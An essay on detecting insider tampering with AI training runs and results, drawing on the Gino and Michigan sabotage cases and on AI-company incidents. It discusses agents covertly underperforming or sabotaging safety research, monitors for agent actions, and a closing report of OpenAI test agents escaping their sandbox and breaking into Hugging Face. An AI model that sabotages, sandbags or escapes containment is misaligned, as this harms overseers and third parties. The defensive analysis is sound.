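# Detecting insider tampering with machine learning experiments and training runs

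## What insider tampering is and how detection is measured

Insider tampering in machine learning is a deliberate, concealed change to code, data, a model or a result by someone with legitimate access to it, such as a researcher, engineer, contractor or intern. Passwords and firewalls do little to stop insiders, who can make harmful changes through the same access they use for ordinary work. Other sciences have long had researchers who invent data or sabotage colleagues' experiments, and have developed statistical tests on reported numbers, audits of laboratory records and repeat experiments to catch them. How useful these methods are in an AI laboratory depends on what tampering looks like there and how often each method is wrong.

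Insiders now include AI agents as well as staff, because laboratories give these models, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, access to their code and machines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that agents at the company, which makes the Claude models, run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led", a measure from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, means that the model does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Claude also made over 90% of the company's code contributions in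 September, according to a financial news report, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which cites an amended version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public.

An agent that writes most of a laboratory's code has more opportunities to tamper with it than any single employee. But current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covertly underperforming, according to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). Developers take the possibility of sabotage seriously enough to write formal risk reports about it, and outsiders check them. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude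 Opus 4.6.

### One model, from data to score

Laboratories train a language model on a dataset, usually a very large collection of text that engineers have filtered, stripped of duplicates and mixed in chosen proportions. An insider could add, remove or relabel documents, or alter the filter. If someone recorded a cryptographic hash of the approved dataset (a short fingerprint that changes when any part of the file changes), a later comparison will reveal that the dataset has changed. It won't show why, and most changes have ordinary causes, since engineers often rebuild datasets.

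An insider can also tamper with the training code or its configuration, the list of settings that govern the run. A harmful change can be as small as one number, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the model's parameters move at each step. Version-control software normally records who changed each line of the main code and when, but an edit to a shared software library or to the settings of a running job may bypass it.

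A training run is a loop. The computer feeds the model a batch of data, measures how wrong its predictions are (the loss), works out in which direction to adjust each parameter (the gradient), adjusts them, and starts again, perhaps hundreds of thousands of times across thousands of processors. An insider could interrupt the loop, change its settings midway or corrupt some of the arithmetic. This may leave a jump or an unexplained gap in the run log, which records the loss, the gradient size, restarts and configuration changes, but failing hardware causes jumps and gaps too. An insider who can edit the log can also remove the evidence, unless the laboratory keeps an append-only log, in which nobody can alter or remove an entry without leaving a detectable sign.

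During training, the computer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the model's parameters. An insider could replace this file, edit it, or train the model further on other data and save the result in its place. Nobody can see the change by reading the file, because it consists of billions of numbers with no individual meaning. Checking the file against a stored hash will reveal a swap. Re-execution may also reveal one. In re-execution, someone repeats the recorded training steps from the previous checkpoint and compares the result with the saved copy.

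Then the laboratory evaluates the finished model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. An insider can manipulate the marking rule, the wording of the questions, the choice of checkpoint, or the number of attempts from which the best is picked. If the laboratory stores the answer to each question, a colleague can mark them again. Last, a person or an agent copies the score into a table, and may change it or leave out other inconvenient results. A falsified score will disagree with the stored answers, if those still exist.

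Nearly every trace in this sequence is a mismatch with a hash, answer or log that somebody stored beforehand, out of the insider's reach. A laboratory without such records has nothing to compare against.

Some tampering leaves no mismatch. Shenoy and colleagues had a human researcher run AI safety experiments honestly and then again with the aim of reaching a wrong conclusion. They gave their auditors a list of the forms sabotage might take, which included errors in code, selective reporting, deliberately poor experimental design, and structuring an experiment so that it answers a different question from the one posed. When the flaw is in the choice of what to run, the code can match its record and the score can be accurate.

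### Runs, checkpoints and results as targets

Where to look for tampering depends on the insider's aim. An insider may want to sabotage a training run, altering it so that it fails, wastes computing time or misleads the people who rely on it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accused an intern of something like this in 2024. The damage may be obvious at once, as when training collapses, or the model may be slightly worse than it should have been. The second kind is much harder to notice because nobody knows exactly how good the model should have been.

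An insider who produces a poisoned checkpoint wants the model to look healthy, pass its tests and go into use while carrying a behaviour its developers did not intend. The usual method is to plant training data that teach the behaviour, which is called poisoning. The behaviour is often a backdoor, which stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. Ordinary benchmark scores are little help in detecting this tampering, since a competent insider will have avoided changing them.

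An insider can falsify results without damaging any model, by changing, omitting or inventing them so that the report no longer matches what happened. This kind of tampering most closely resembles fraud in other sciences, and the statistical methods used to detect fraud there seem best suited to it because they work on reported numbers. They are less useful against a poisoned checkpoint whose scores were measured and reported accurately.

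The targets overlap. Planted data can sabotage a run as well as poison a model, and an insider who has done either may falsify a result to hide it.

### Error, effect and intent

An investigator has to determine separately whether something is wrong, whether it changed the conclusion, and whether somebody did it deliberately, and if so, who. Shenoy and colleagues defined sabotage for their auditors as any deliberate action that would cause an experiment to reach an incorrect main result, which requires an error, an effect and an intention. They also listed problems that auditors should not count as sabotage: mistakes that the researcher caught and corrected in time, messy code, known logging failures, and reasonable errors that did not change the main conclusion.

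Shenoy and colleagues sorted the flaws their researcher planted into major and minor ones. A flaw was major if it had to be corrected to avoid seriously distorting the main conclusion. In one experiment, the researcher left out an available technique and so obtained a false negative, which was major; training on half as many examples as the honest version weakened the effect and counted as minor. The clearest way to tell whether a flaw changed the conclusion is to fix it, rerun the experiment and compare the results. That is expensive, and even Shenoy and colleagues did not carefully establish the separate effect of every flaw this way. If a training run occupied thousands of processors for weeks, a laboratory is unlikely to repeat it on suspicion alone.

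Seed variation complicates the comparison further. Two runs with identical code and data still differ a little if they start from different random values or take the data in a different order. If honest repeats of a run differ by a percentage point on a benchmark, one rerun cannot show that a flaw lowered the score by half a point. Showing that takes several reruns, which raises the cost proportionally.

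Intent is the hardest of the three to establish because honest bugs can look the same as sabotage. In another of the sabotaged experiments, the researcher set the learning rate much too low, which researchers often do by accident. The line in the configuration file is the same whether the person who typed it was malicious, hurried or new to the job. Shenoy and colleagues left room for ordinary mistakes in their honest experiments because telling an honest failure from interference was part of the auditors' task. They write that finding a methodological flaw or an incorrect conclusion "does not by itself establish sabotage".

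Evidence of intent therefore has to come from the circumstances around the flaw, such as whether the change skipped the usual review, whether somebody deleted log entries afterwards, and whether the same person's errors over many projects always favour the same conclusion. Even then, a name in a log identifies only an account, which several people may share. When a harmful edit comes from an agent working under an employee's credentials, the source could be the model itself, the employee who instructed it, or a third person who planted instructions in material the agent read. The agent may also have made an honest mistake.

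A laboratory can respond to an error and its effects without determining whether anyone intended them. It can discard the checkpoint, repair the code and repeat the run without accusing anyone. I think dismissing someone should require stronger evidence than making these repairs, and the repairs should not wait for that evidence.

 The evidence that would justify a repair is far weaker than the evidence that would justify a dismissal.

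### How often a method is right

Two rates describe any detection method. Sensitivity is the share of real tampering that the method flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest work that it flags. Neither rate is enough to judge a method by itself, because a method can reach a sensitivity of 100% by flagging everything or a false-positive rate of zero by flagging nothing.

Most methods give each item a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more tampering but also flags more honest work. To compare methods without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. For example, suppose two tampered projects score 70 and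 40, and three honest ones score 50, 30 and 20. The tampered project scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one tampered and one honest project, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Ties count as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The AUROC leaves out the base rate, which is how common tampering is among the items under examination. The base rate decides how far anyone should believe a flag. Suppose a method has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and a laboratory applies it to 10,000 projects of which 1% contain tampering. Of the 100 tampered projects it flags 80 and misses 20. Of the 9,900 honest projects it flags 5%, which is 495. The laboratory now has 575 flags, and 80 of them are right, or about 14%. In general:

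share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

Better sensitivity hardly helps. If the method caught every case, the share would rise only to about 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate does much more, as the same formula shows with sensitivity held at 80%:

| Base rate | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
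|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% of flags right | 7.4% | 44% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% | 89% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% | 99% |

Nobody has a good estimate of the base rate of tampering in AI laboratories, so it is unclear which row applies. Blind tests of auditors avoid this problem by making tampering common. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors to expect tampering in half of all cases. They calculate that at a base rate of 1%, only about 1.6% of those auditors' flags would be correct. They present this calculation as an illustration, since auditors who expected tampering to be rare might judge differently.

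A flag that is right 14% of the time is still useful because it raises the chance that a project was tampered with from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 7. That justifies a closer look but is far from enough to accuse anyone. If a second method with the same two rates also flagged the project, the chance would rise to about 72%, provided that the two methods' errors are independent. Often they aren't. An honest bug that produces a strange loss curve may well produce a strange benchmark score too, and then both methods raise a false alarm about tampering by an innocent engineer, even though the bug is real.

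The choice of item also matters, because a laboratory that checks every action of its agents has far more items to check than one that checks projects. Anthropic's monitoring, which looks for dangerous actions in general and not only tampering, covered more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them before they took effect, IT之家 reported. A second system reviews agents' finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. About 50 of those, the ones with the highest priority, reach a human reviewer.

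## How fabrication and sabotage were uncovered in other sciences

We don't know what share of research fraud universities catch, because nobody knows how many cases they have missed. But some individual cases are well documented, and two of them resemble the threats an AI laboratory faces. Harvard University investigated four studies by Francesca Gino, a business school professor who studied dishonesty, and concluded that she had committed research misconduct. Gino denies it, and no court has decided whether she did. Vipul Bhrigu, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, secretly sabotaged a colleague's experiments for months and eventually confessed.

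### Out-of-order rows in a study of honesty

The Gino case began with outsiders. Professors Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson run Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspect data. In 2021, they and a group of anonymous researchers examined studies that Gino had co-authored and sent Harvard Business School a report on four of them. The Harvard Crimson reported that the school also received an anonymous complaint against Gino that October.

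One of the four was an experiment from a 2012 paper. In it, 101 people solved puzzles for a dollar each, then filled in a form stating their earnings and travel costs. Some signed the form at the top, some at the bottom and some not at all. The paper reported that people who signed at the top cheated much less. Their average travel claim was $5.27, against $9.62 for those who signed at the bottom.

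*Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) examined publicly available data from an experiment that compared signing a form at the top with signing it at the bottom. The rows seemed to be sorted by experimental condition and then by participant number, but eight rows in the two signing conditions broke the pattern. Two adjacent rows had the same participant number and personal details, and six had numbers out of sequence. The bloggers knew of no sort command that would produce this order, so they inferred that someone had moved rows or changed numbers by hand. They then compared the travel claims in those eight rows alone and found a very large difference between signing at the top and at the bottom, in the direction the original paper had predicted.

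The spreadsheet held a second trace in calcChain, one of the smaller files that make up an Excel file. It lists the order in which Excel calculates the formulas. When a user drags a row with a formula elsewhere, the formula can keep its old position in the list. For example, if a times table has one formula per row and someone drags the seventh row to the bottom, its formula can still be listed between those of the sixth and eighth rows, which shows where the row used to be.

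In the honesty data, participant 7 was in row 70, among the people who signed at the bottom. The list placed that row between rows 3 and 4, which held participants 3 and 10 from the group that did not sign, so 7 would fit there in numerical order. Three of the other five out-of-sequence rows also seemed to have come from a different condition. Another was harder to interpret, and the last appeared to have moved within its own condition, which would not have affected the result.

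In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, Gino disputes nearly every step. She writes that Microsoft describes the list only as the order in which Excel last calculated the cells, and that Excel can rearrange it to save time. In her own tests, sorting a sheet or dragging a formula down a column also disturbed the order, while copying and pasting moved data without leaving any sign. By her count, 67 of the 101 rows had at least one entry out of order, and rows with numbering errors were no more likely to have one than the others (6 out of 10, against 61 out of 91).

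She also objects to the bloggers' choice of rows. They left out another pair with a duplicate number and left the control group out of their comparison. When Gino analysed the ten rows that she thinks the bloggers' rule should have picked, across all three conditions, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.099). She attributes the disorder to assistants typing in the data from stacks of paper forms, a few of which were out of sequence, but the forms no longer exist.

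These objections are a good reason not to use calcChain to screen all spreadsheets for tampering. If ordinary use can disturb the list, a laboratory that flagged every disturbed spreadsheet would accuse many honest people. The objections are weaker against the finding about participant 7. Gino counted how many rows were out of order, but her count doesn't account for where each row seems to have come from, and random disturbance would rarely put a row back exactly where its number belongs. A muddled stack of paper could explain the sequence, but not why the misplaced forms had such extreme values, which Gino attributes to chance.

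### Comparing the published data with earlier files

Harvard could settle some of this directly because it had access to earlier versions of the data. It hired a forensic firm to compare them with the published versions, and Gino's lawsuit made parts of the firm's findings public. For the honesty study, the firm had a file from the study's research assistant. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) report in *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5* that the firm matched 90 of the 101 published rows to that file by participant number and condition. Of the 11 participants it could not match, six were in both files but under different conditions.

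The bloggers had flagged eight participant numbers as suspicious, including one in the control group. All eight were among the 11 that the firm could not match, and the bloggers put the odds of doing this by luck at about one in a billion. They had decided not to flag the second pair of duplicates, which Gino says they should have included, because the two people had different personal details and the repeated number looked like a typing error. The assistant's file already contained that pair, but it had only one copy of the participant whose duplicate the bloggers did flag.

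The comparison also showed how much the bloggers had missed. Their method produced few false positives in this case, but according to the firm, 52% of responses contained entries that someone had modified "without apparent cause". If that means about 52 of the 101 rows, the bloggers had flagged only one altered row in six.

The clearest comparison comes from a 2020 study whose original data were still on Qualtrics, an online survey service. The study asked 599 people to write about their hopes, their duties or the previous day, then rate how morally impure a networking event would make them feel. The written answers were distinctive enough for investigators to match each person across the Qualtrics and published files. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, counted 168 rows that differed, including 104 with different impurity ratings. The published ratings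 were higher for 88 people who wrote about duties and lower for 16 who wrote about hopes. Both changes favoured the hypothesis, and the reported effect is absent from the Qualtrics data.

Gino suggested that the published file might be the genuine one, and that someone with her password might have altered the data on Qualtrics. Simmons tested this against the words that participants had written about the event. One person wrote "dirty" and, on Qualtrics, gave the event the highest possible rating for impurity. In the published file, that person's rating is the lowest possible. Across the 104 altered rows, the ratings on Qualtrics agree with what people wrote and the published ratings contradict it. Gino's explanation is therefore very implausible, since an intruder would have had to turn nonsensical answers into sensible ones. Simmons needed to make this argument only because the original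 data were in an account that Gino controlled.

A third study, a 2015 experiment, led to a dispute over whether its data had been changed by accident. Harvard's hearing committee found 154 differences between the source data and the analysed data. The reported effect was strong in the published data and absent from the data that the forensic firm rebuilt from the survey files. Byrne (2025), in *Francesca Gino's Best Case Against The Harvard Business School*, reproduces a rebuttal by Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who believes Gino is innocent. Lessig writes that one accidental swap of a block of cells and two accidental copies would produce exactly these 154 differences, and that 48% of the changes did not strengthen the result. Somebody altering individual cells to improve the result would almost never make the same set of changes.

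That is a strong argument against cell-by-cell editing. It is much weaker evidence about intent, because a person can swap a block of cells on purpose as easily as by accident. Lessig's complaint about the investigation seems more serious. He says that Harvard did not interview the assistants who cleaned the data, and that it collected files only from Gino's own computer and survey account, so several intermediate versions are missing. Without them, it is hard to tell who made a change or at what stage.

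### A file with two dates

In October 2023, after the business school had put her on unpaid leave, Gino announced on her website that she had found the correct dataset for the honesty study and that Harvard had used the wrong one. Harvard says she fabricated the dataset she claimed to have found. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes the evidence, which comes from a report by Julian Ackert, a forensic expert working for Harvard. Neither man is neutral. Gino had also sued Simonsohn and his co-bloggers, though she later dropped them from the case.

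Harvard had copied Gino's work laptop in 2021 and 2024. Ackert found the disputed file only in the 2024 copy. The 2021 copy had a file with the same name in the same folder, but with different contents.

The disputed file also had two conflicting dates. Excel stores the time of the last save inside the file, and the operating system keeps its own date in a catalogue of files. Saving a spreadsheet updates both. Copying it updates only the operating system's date, so that date can be later than Excel's but, in normal use, should never be earlier. Excel's date was 23 September 2023, and the operating system's was 17 July 2010. Ackert concluded that someone had manually backdated the file. Excel's date alone would not have been suspicious, since Gino could have found an old file and saved it again.

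Mac computers also keep a system log. It recorded that someone opened the laptop at 5:31 p.m. on 23 September 2023, plugged in a USB drive a minute later and, 18 seconds after that, copied a version of the file from the drive over the existing one. The version on the drive contained the username of a different computer, which Ackert believes was a personal laptop that Gino bought in 2023.

Gino denied all of this in a sworn statement. She said that the file was genuine, that she had found it in about the summer of 2023 among materials from her former office, and that neither she nor anyone acting for her had backdated it or overwritten data to destroy evidence. The log cannot show who was using the computer. Harvard's 2021 copy is the hardest evidence to explain away, because Harvard took it two years before the dispute over this file and later activity on Gino's laptop could not change it.

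The file matters because the 2010 records leave a short period unaccounted for. The assistant emailed the finished data on a Friday afternoon, and Gino saved them on Saturday evening. Less than 22 hours later, she sent her co-authors results from a version with three extra participants and many changed values. Simonsohn argues that nobody else had time to make those changes. A genuine copy of the changed data from that Saturday would have shown that the changes had already been made by then.

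Lessig, writing before Ackert's report became public, argued that the assistant's file was only an interim version that still needed cleaning. The file listed 98 people, but Gino has payment receipts for 101, which Lessig says match the published file. The hearing committee wrote that Gino had not provided the receipts, but Lessig says they are in the record. However, the assistant sent the same data again nine days later, still without any of the changes, which would be odd if she had cleaned the data in the meantime.

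Harvard took away Gino's tenure in May 2025, the first time it had done this to a professor since it formalised its modern tenure rules eight decades ago, according to *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard 'Tries To Completely Sidestep' The Central Question* (Ethier, 2026). Her lawsuit was due to go to trial on 7 December 2026, but in early November the judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). He found that Harvard had a substantial basis in evidence for its decision, but stressed that he was not ruling on whether Gino had committed misconduct.

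Later that month Gino asked him to reconsider her claim for breach of contract. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that the court has not entered a final judgment. Harvard's defamation claim against Gino, which concerns the disputed file, and its request for sanctions over alleged destruction of evidence are still open. Gino also says that Harvard's finding on the 2020 study relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts rejected. Five years after the first report, the comparisons have shown that the published data differ from earlier files and that the differences changed the results, but the two sides still disagree about who was responsible and why.

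### Spoiled cell cultures at Michigan

Vipul Bhrigu worked in Theodora Ross's cancer laboratory, where the experiments of a graduate student, Heather Ames, kept failing. Whenever she corrected one error, another appeared. *Two counts of misconduct* (Waters and Grant, 2011) reports that her suspicion grew when the same experiments worked in her boyfriend's laboratory. Ames had in effect run a controlled test, keeping the experimenter and procedure the same while changing the place and the people who had access to it. An AI laboratory could do something similar by repeating a failing run on machines that the usual staff and agents cannot access.

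The test pointed to the laboratory but not to a person, and people first suspected Ames. Ross (2011), in *NSABB Public Consultation on Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability*, described the case to a US advisory board on biosecurity. On 28 February 2010, Ames showed Ross a flask of the liquid used to feed cells, which smelled strongly of alcohol. Ross called ten professors for advice that day. They told her to relax, because experiments often fail and Ames was probably sabotaging her own to have an excuse. Ross found this plausible because the sabotage was so obvious. She told Ames she would be happy to forget the conversation, but Ames persisted.

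University officials also thought Ames was the likely culprit and had Ross send her to a therapist, who was unsure. More cultures died. The police came reluctantly and suggested locks, which Ross rejected because she wanted to catch whoever was responsible. A detective decided Ames was the main suspect and gave her a lie detector test. She passed, but Ross still considered her one of the most likely suspects. Ross also began to wonder whether she might be killing the cultures herself without knowing it.

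Finally they hid cameras in the laboratory. The footage showed Bhrigu taking his own experiments out of the refrigerator, then returning with a spray bottle of ethanol and rummaging inside (*Lab Sabotage*, Scientific American). He was the only member of the laboratory nobody had suspected, and Ross remembered him as friendly and unusually cooperative. He denied everything until the police told him about the video, then confessed (*Findings of Research Misconduct*, Federal Register, 2011). He later said he had been under "internal pressure" and wanted to slow Ames down (Moseman, *The Peculiar Case of a Postdoc Sabotaging His Colleague's Cell Cultures*, 2010).

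Bhrigu pleaded guilty to malicious destruction of property, a misdemeanour. The court sentenced him to probation and ordered him to repay about $30,000 for materials, tuition and salaries during the months of sabotage. Ross estimated that she lost most of a year to the affair.

Ten professors, university officials, a therapist and a detective with a lie detector had failed to identify Bhrigu as the saboteur, and several of them had suspected his victim. Ross concluded that "One good experiment (cameras) is worth more than gazillion expert opinions." The cameras worked because Bhrigu did not know about them and could not edit what they recorded. Harvard's 2021 copy of the laptop was useful for much the same reason. Gino's receipts and the data in her survey account may be genuine, but they have carried less weight because she controlled them. An append-only log protects an AI laboratory in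 the same way only if the people and agents it records cannot switch it off.

### Whether sabotage counts as research misconduct

Ross ended her account by asking whether the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees research funded by the US Public Health Service, should treat sabotage as scientific misconduct. In January 2011, she believed it did not. Three months later, the office ruled that Bhrigu had committed misconduct. It found that he had tampered with materials for five experiments, switched the labels on four dishes of cells and added ethanol to Ames's cultures, and that these acts had put false results into the research record. It barred him from US government contracts for three years.

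A spokesperson told Waters and Grant that the office normally treats the destruction of research materials as property damage. It made an exception in this case because Bhrigu worked in the same laboratory and had altered the experimental results. US officials debated in the 1990s whether sabotage was misconduct and left it out of the federal definition on the grounds that it could be punished under other rules, according to the Brazilian science magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP* (2014). The philosopher Lisa Rasmussen told *Science* that a later case at Yale should count as misconduct because it involved tampering with results.

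By this reasoning, an insider who wipes out a training run has damaged property, while one who quietly skews it so that colleagues report wrong results has committed misconduct. Skewing a run is harder to detect and probably does more harm. A private AI company would usually be outside the office's authority, so it would need its own rule covering both acts.

### How misconduct usually comes to light

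Insiders like Ames, who noticed something wrong and refused to drop it, expose most known frauds. *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science* (Stroebe et al., 2012) collected known cases to examine how they were discovered and whether peer review and repeat experiments work well as safeguards. Whistleblowers with inside information exposed most of them, according to a summary by The Embassy of Good Science, a research ethics website. The review *Addressing researcher fraud* also names people close to the research as the most common source of first allegations. It adds that whistleblowers often suffer badly for speaking up, even when they are right, and that some accusations grow out of personal quarrels.

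Statistical analysis sometimes provides the first evidence of misconduct. In 2012 the social psychologist Dirk Smeesters resigned from Erasmus University after a committee found the results in two of his papers highly unlikely on statistical grounds. He could not produce the raw data and told the committee that he had selected data to get a significant result. By contrast, insiders had exposed psychology's three previous big fraud cases, according to National Geographic's *Why a new case of misconduct in psychology heralds interesting times*.

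The share of discovered frauds that a method accounts for depends on how often people use it as well as on how well it works, so a larger share for colleagues does not show that they detect fraud better than statistical tests do. Suppose colleagues notice 5% of 1,000 frauds, or 50, while analysts test only 20 other fraudulent papers and catch half, or 10. Colleagues would then account for 50 of the 60 discoveries, about 83%, although the test was ten times as sensitive. Stroebe and colleagues also used a convenience sample, made up of cases that were easy to find, so even the share among discovered frauds is uncertain.

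Undiscovered fraud is probably common. *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law* (Eckhartt and Ruxton, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of surveys in which almost 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. The true figure is probably higher, since people have good reasons not to admit it.

The cases that come to light are also likely to be the careless ones. Bhrigu used a liquid that anyone could smell, and kept using it for weeks after Ames complained. Whoever altered the honesty data left rows visibly out of order. Ames and the bloggers would probably not have caught someone who made one small change and then stopped, and that person would not appear in any study of how people catch fraud.

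## Case reports from AI companies

AI companies have disclosed few cases of suspected tampering, and most of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves. Only one case, involving OpenAI's agents, is publicly documented in as much detail as the Gino case.

### A disrupted training project at ByteDance

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media alleged that an intern had planted malicious code in ByteDance's AI training system. They claimed the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost millions of dollars. Some also alleged that the intern had attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless".

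ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training that summer, but said the claims about the scale were exaggerated (TechNode, 2024). It said the interference did not affect its commercial projects, online business or large models. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports both the claims and ByteDance's response, although its headline presents a rumoured loss of $10 million as fact.

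ByteDance gave more of its account in November, in an internal memo and a lawsuit. It alleges that the intern, a doctoral student surnamed Tian, was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, and altered code in June and July 2024 to disrupt one research project. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August and informed the university. It is demanding 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), a further 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. Mo and Goh note in a Reuters report that suing an intern for such a large sum is unusual in China. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the sum was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. If so, the damage was about a ninth of the rumoured $10 million.

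TechNode reports that Tian has repeatedly denied involvement. A Beijing court accepted the case, but no judgment appears to be public, so the allegation remains unproven. The published accounts also omit how ByteDance noticed the interference and which records connected it to Tian, the details another laboratory would most want to know. If the company's dates are right, the interference went on for weeks. That would not be surprising, since research runs often fail for ordinary reasons, as Heather Ames's cell cultures might have.

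### Davis Lu's conviction for sabotage

We have to look outside AI for a case that prosecutors have proved in court. Davis Lu was a software developer at a company in Ohio. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identifies the company as Eaton, a power management firm. His case involved no AI model, but he had the kind of access that engineers at an AI laboratory have.

A reorganisation in 2018 reduced Lu's responsibilities and his access to the company's systems. By 4 August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers and stopped people logging in, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Convicted of Sabotaging his Employer’s Computer Systems and Deleting Data*. He also deleted colleagues' profile files and wrote a kill switch to lock out every user if the company disabled his account. The kill switch activated when the company dismissed him on 9 September and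 affected thousands of users around the world.

Server crashes are common, so the crashes alone would have been weak evidence of a crime. But Lu had named the kill switch "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's directory of accounts. He had named another piece of code with the Japanese word for destruction. His search history showed that he had looked up how to hide running programs and delete files quickly. He also deleted encrypted data on the day the company told him to hand in his laptop.

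Prosecutors charged Lu in April 2021. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and that August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*. The sentence came six years after the sabotage, even though Lu had put his initials in the code. An engineer who sabotaged a training run by changing one number in a settings file would leave much less evidence. The search history and deleted data would still help if the laboratory had kept records of them.

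### Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

Insiders can also alter a product already in public use. This happened twice in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Both times, somebody changed the system prompt, the written instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation.

In February, users who asked Grok to reveal its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said the company reversed it once users pointed it out. The change was unapproved, but it fits the definition of tampering poorly because it was hardly concealed. Grok would show the line to anyone who asked.

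The second change is closer to insider tampering. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, and users noticed within hours. xAI said publicly that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes and modified the prompt to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

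The statement did not name the person or explain the motive, and outsiders have no access to the records behind it. The February episode had given xAI about three months' warning that one employee acting alone could change the prompt.

People noticed the May change quickly because its effects were absurd and public. A subtler instruction could have lasted much longer if xAI had relied on users to complain. But a prompt is one of the easiest things to protect, because it is a short text that software can compare with the approved version every few minutes.

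### Disputed scores for Reflection 70B and Llama 4

Outsiders have also caught misleading evaluation results, mostly by testing the models themselves. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran a small AI company called HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B and called it the world's best open model. He had built it on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using training data from Glaive, a startup run by Sahil Chaudhary. Within days, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that the released model did worse than the Llama model it was built on.

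Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a version running on a private server. This version did better, but users found signs that the server was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude, which Chaudhary denied. In October, Chaudhary published a post-mortem with new scores. Most were close to the originals, but the score on MATH (competition problems) fell from about 80% to 71%, and the score on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) from about 99% to 95%. Chaudhary attributed the difference to a bug in the evaluation code.

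If that explanation is right, a bug produced the false numbers in the announcement, and nobody falsified them. Bugs that inflate scores are easy to overlook because people rarely look for errors in good results. The accusation about Claude was more serious, since serving another company's model under the name Reflection would have been deception. Testers could not settle it from the released files because they never had a copy of what was running on the server.

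When Meta released the Llama 4 model family in April 2025, it advertised a score that put Llama 4 Maverick second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

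An anonymous post also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, said this was "simply not true". In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had not led the work on Llama 4. His remarks do not support the claim about training on benchmark questions, but they suggest that the problem went beyond one score on one website.

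Selective presentation misleads through the choice of numbers, though each number is accurate, unlike in falsification. The LMArena score was selective presentation, because people had voted for that version and Meta's announcement labeled it experimental. LeCun's claim is harder to classify. If a company says which version earned each score, readers can discount the results. If it lists the best scores of several versions under one name, it is describing a model that does not exist, and I would call that falsification. Testing many versions and reporting only the best also inflates the score through luck, even if nobody intends to mislead.

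### OpenAI's agents as insiders

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off, but nobody had told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. Many of their tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

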